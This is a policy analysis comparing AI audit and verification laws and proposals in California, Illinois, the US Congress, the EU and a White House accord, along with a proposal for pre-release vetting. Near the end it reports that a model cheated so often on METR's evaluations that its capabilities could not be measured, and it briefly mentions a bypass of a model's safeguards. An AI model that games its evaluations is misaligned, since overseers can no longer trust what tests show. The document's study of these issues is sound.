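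Under AB 1405, licensed accountants can follow their profession's own standards instead of the registry's rules on independence and reporting. This should make it easier for the Big Four firms to take part, but those standards were not designed for AI. Whoever does the audit, AB 1405 requires only that the client receive the report, so the public may never see it.

The second law, SB 813, creates a process for recognising auditors with expertise in AI risk, called independent verification organisations. A state agency must publish the criteria for designating them by 2028. These organisations can charge the companies they assess, as long as payment does not depend on the result. Each must report annually on its methods and funding, but need not report what it found at any company.

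No company has to hire one of these organisations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the scheme as a "voluntary flexible framework". Companies have one incentive to volunteer. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that the system went through an audit under a recognised standard, although this does not settle the case.

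An earlier version of SB 813 would have had a new state commission write the audit standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The commission would have set minimum standards based on California law and more demanding ones based on emerging best practice. The final law leaves the agency to identify standards with help from working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An auditor's designation will therefore show that it is qualified, but not necessarily that its audits are demanding.

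Illinois will require audits but will not license auditors. Developers could choose their Illinois auditors from the registry in California, which will regulate auditors but not require audits. That registry may not open until a year after the Illinois duty begins.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require outside reviews and license some of the reviewers. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. As first drafted, it would require two separate reviews, both with the same computing power threshold that Illinois uses.

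| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER compliance audit | FRONTIER assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of company | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Standard | The Act's safety duties, including following the company's own framework | The company's own framework, which must meet federal minimum requirements | Whether the company reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level |
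| Reviewer | A competent auditor with no financial interest in the company | A competent auditor with no financial interest in the company | A verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |

The bill counts spending as well as revenue, so it would cover some companies that Illinois does not, such as one that spends $3 billion on AI over three years but earns only $100 million. A Commerce Department official could later raise the thresholds but not lower them. Being unable to lower them could become a problem if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

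The assessment would go further than a compliance audit because the verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate. The bill defines risk reduction as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is permissive for a model that promises large benefits. A model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $1 billion, would pass if its expected benefits were worth $50 billion, although many people might refuse that gamble. The verifier would also need a forecast of the benefits, and the developer has an interest in a high one.

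The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. A verifier that ignored a weakness to please a client could therefore lose its whole business. This deterrent depends on officials discovering such weaknesses, however, and they may discover few before harm occurs.

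Verifiers would also have to warn the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model.

Congress had not passed the bill by the end of November. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing in November. Representative Sam Liccardo told the same outlet that both large AI developers and safety advocates already supported outside auditing. The two sides disagree more about state laws. The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on audits, risk transparency and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would leave more protective state laws in place. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case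 for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was still unpublished.

If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under a divided government. Illinois has partly prepared for a federal law. It will let developers follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of its own, but only if those rules come with audits at least roughly as strict.

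### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it does not require outside testing. Developers that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice agree to have both their own staff and qualified, independent evaluators test their models.

A developer can skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint one. In the second case, the developer must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

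Both exceptions are understandable, since evaluators are scarce and a minor update may not need a new review. But a developer that wrongly believes its model is no riskier than the last one may skip the test that would have revealed the mistake. A developer could also offer such poor terms that every good evaluator refuses. The code partly addresses these problems by requiring signatories to justify any missing outside evaluation to the European Commission's AI Office.

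Signing the code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while other companies have to show compliance in another way. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Meta still has to follow the Act, but it is not bound by the code's commitment to outside testing.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models and evaluate the models itself. It can evaluate a model when the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would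 be €600 million, far above the penalties in Illinois. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

The developer does not decide whether such an evaluation takes place or who conducts it. But the Commission does not have to evaluate every model, so a developer could release several models without undergoing an evaluation.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and notes that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

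The board committee could be useful, because few companies had one responsible for risk in 2025. Directors who received an auditor's findings could question or overrule management. But a company that never hired an auditor would only be breaking a promise, whereas Illinois can fine a company for skipping its audit. It could also fine a large developer that falsely told the public it had been audited.

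OpenAI links its pilot with four assessors to the accord, but none of them is mainly auditing the company's conduct.

### Passing an audit by promising less

Illinois specifies the topics a framework must cover, but not how strict it must be. A developer could set its danger thresholds very high, or promise outside tests only when management finds them useful. An auditor would have to accept this as long as the company followed its framework. The penalties may even encourage vague promises, because they are harder to break than precise ones and so less likely to lead to a fine.

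A developer can also remove a commitment that has become inconvenient. Suppose its framework requires an outside biosecurity test before each release, and the evaluator cannot start until April. The company could remove the requirement on 1 March, release the model on 2 March, and publish the new framework and its justification for the change by 31 March. The auditor would probably find no breach. Customers and employees could object to the justification, but only after the release.

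Supporters of flexible rules reply that standards can follow practice. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification, argues that AI changes too quickly for legislators to write detailed rules and leave them fixed. It favours competing verifiers that can improve their methods. This is a good argument, since a law written in 2023 might have required tests that newer models can recognise or cheat on. Regular audits could also show which promises outsiders can check, and companies could copy each other's best promises.

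Good practice will raise the standard only if someone can make it a requirement. The FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. In Illinois, the state agency can only recommend changes to legislators, starting in 2029. Illinois does require developers to describe how they incorporate recognised standards and best practices, which would make it harder for a company to hide that it ignored them. Until legislators add minimum requirements, the Illinois audit will mainly show whether a company keeps its commitments. That is useful to know, but a company that promised little could get a cleaner report than one that promised more and fell short.

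AVERI's broader audit standard, which includes best practice, would avoid this problem. The institute supports mandatory audits for all frontier developers. Its director of US policy, Nat Purser, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models become more powerful.

### Vetting models before release

A yearly audit may come too late to affect the release of a dangerous model. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) proposes that Congress require an independent review of every frontier model before release and block any model that fails. Sexton, an adviser at the think tank Third Way, points out that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public.

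Sexton argues that the government already controls some releases, but without a predictable process. On 12 June 2026, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 model. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had made the model safe. Sexton says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, but the government treated it very differently.

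Sexton would let either CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, or licensed private verifiers run the reviews. CAISI can use classified information more easily, but he considers its $15 million budget too small and wants it to receive at least $100 million a year. A government reviewer might also be slow, and a president could use it to punish a disfavoured company. Private verifiers would be more independent of the White House, but they would depend on fees from the developers they review. To limit the damage from mistakes, Sexton wants decisions to be temporary and reversible where possible, and he would give access first to trusted defenders of critical infrastructure.

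He criticises the FRONTIER Act because it does not require anyone to decide whether a model is safe before it is released to the public. Officials could step in if a verifier reported an imminent catastrophe, but a model with serious weaknesses that posed no imminent danger could still go on sale. Fathom supports the bill but also wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix such weaknesses early.

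Mandatory vetting would face a difficult measurement problem. METR could not reliably measure what GPT-5.6 Sol could do because the model cheated so often. A result like that might block a release if the developer had to prove that its model was safe, but the model might be released if the reviewer had to prove that it was dangerous. Sexton does not say who would bear the burden of proof, although this could affect more releases than the choice between CAISI and private verifiers. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe and effective, but they have established methods for running clinical trials, and AI developers have no equivalent yet.

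A decision at release would also come too late for incidents during internal tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Sexton wants safety evaluations throughout development, but the binding decision he proposes comes only at the end. The FRONTIER Act would handle such incidents better, because the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders could restrict a model while its developer was still working on it.
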